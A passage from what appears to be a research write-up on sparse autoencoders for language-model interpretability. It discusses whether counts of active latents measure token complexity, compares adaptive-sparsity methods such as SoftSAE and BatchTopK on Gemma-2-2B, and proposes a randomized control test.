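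### Comparing tokens within one autoencoder

The count can still be useful for comparing tokens, even if 40 active latents do not correspond to 40 concepts. Within one autoencoder, all tokens share the same dictionary and thresholds. If these make every count 50% too high, the ranking of tokens by complexity is still correct.

The count is also exactly the number of latents a person has to look at to read the autoencoder's description of a token. Because $B$ and $D$ are the same for all tokens, the count is proportional to the limit on description length from Ayonrinde and colleagues. In their GPT-2 example, each additional latent adds about 21.6 bits. A more efficient code would give common latents shorter names. Naming a latent that fires on a fifth of tokens would then take about 2 bits, and naming one that fires on one token in 10,000 would take about 13. Adding up these bits for a token's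 active latents would give a finer measure than the count, and researchers could test it against dimension and surprisal in the same way.

This defence fails when the distortion differs between tokens, which can happen when their vectors differ in length. The safest comparisons are therefore between occurrences of the same word at similar positions and with similar vector lengths. The order should also be the same in a second autoencoder trained from a different starting point.

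### Letting sparsity vary by token

A mismatch would weaken one argument for adaptive autoencoders, that the number of active latents should follow the local dimension, but it would not show that all tokens need the same number of latents. *Projecting Assumptions* argues that using a fixed K amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same dimension. That assumption can be wrong whether or not existing counts track dimension.

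Stępień and colleagues describe the variation in BatchTopK counts as "largely incidental", because several high scores may reflect redundancy or noise instead of distinct concepts. But their own autoencoder, SoftSAE, has a similar problem. The network that chooses its number of latents is trained mainly on the reconstruction error and a limit on the average count, so training can favour adding a redundant latent if it reduces the error. In tests on images, artefacts also affected the predicted number. Blurring part of a picture lowered it more than covering that part with a black rectangle did, apparently because the network processed the rectangle's sharp edges as information.

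The benefits in Gemma-2-2B were mixed. With a target of 80 active latents, SoftSAE averaged 74.4 and explained 87.4% of the variance, while BatchTopK averaged 75.6 and explained 88.2%. SoftSAE did better on feature absorption, a fault in which a specific latent takes over part of the role of a more general one. It scored 0.093 (lower is better), compared with 0.116 for BatchTopK and 0.159 for TopK.

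Choosing the number of latents from a poor measure of complexity could damage the dictionary. If a rule such as AdaptiveK's complexity score gives a token fewer latents than it has features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result suggests that training will mix features within latents to reduce the error. All tokens share one dictionary, so the mixed latents would also affect tokens that were given enough latents.

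A more direct test of adaptive sparsity would adapt the random control suggested for AdaptiveK. It would give a larger K to tokens with higher estimated local dimension, then compare the results with those from assigning the same K values at random. If matching K to dimension did not lower error or improve the latents, local dimension would be a poor guide to how many latents a token needs, even if it correlated with the active counts of existing autoencoders.
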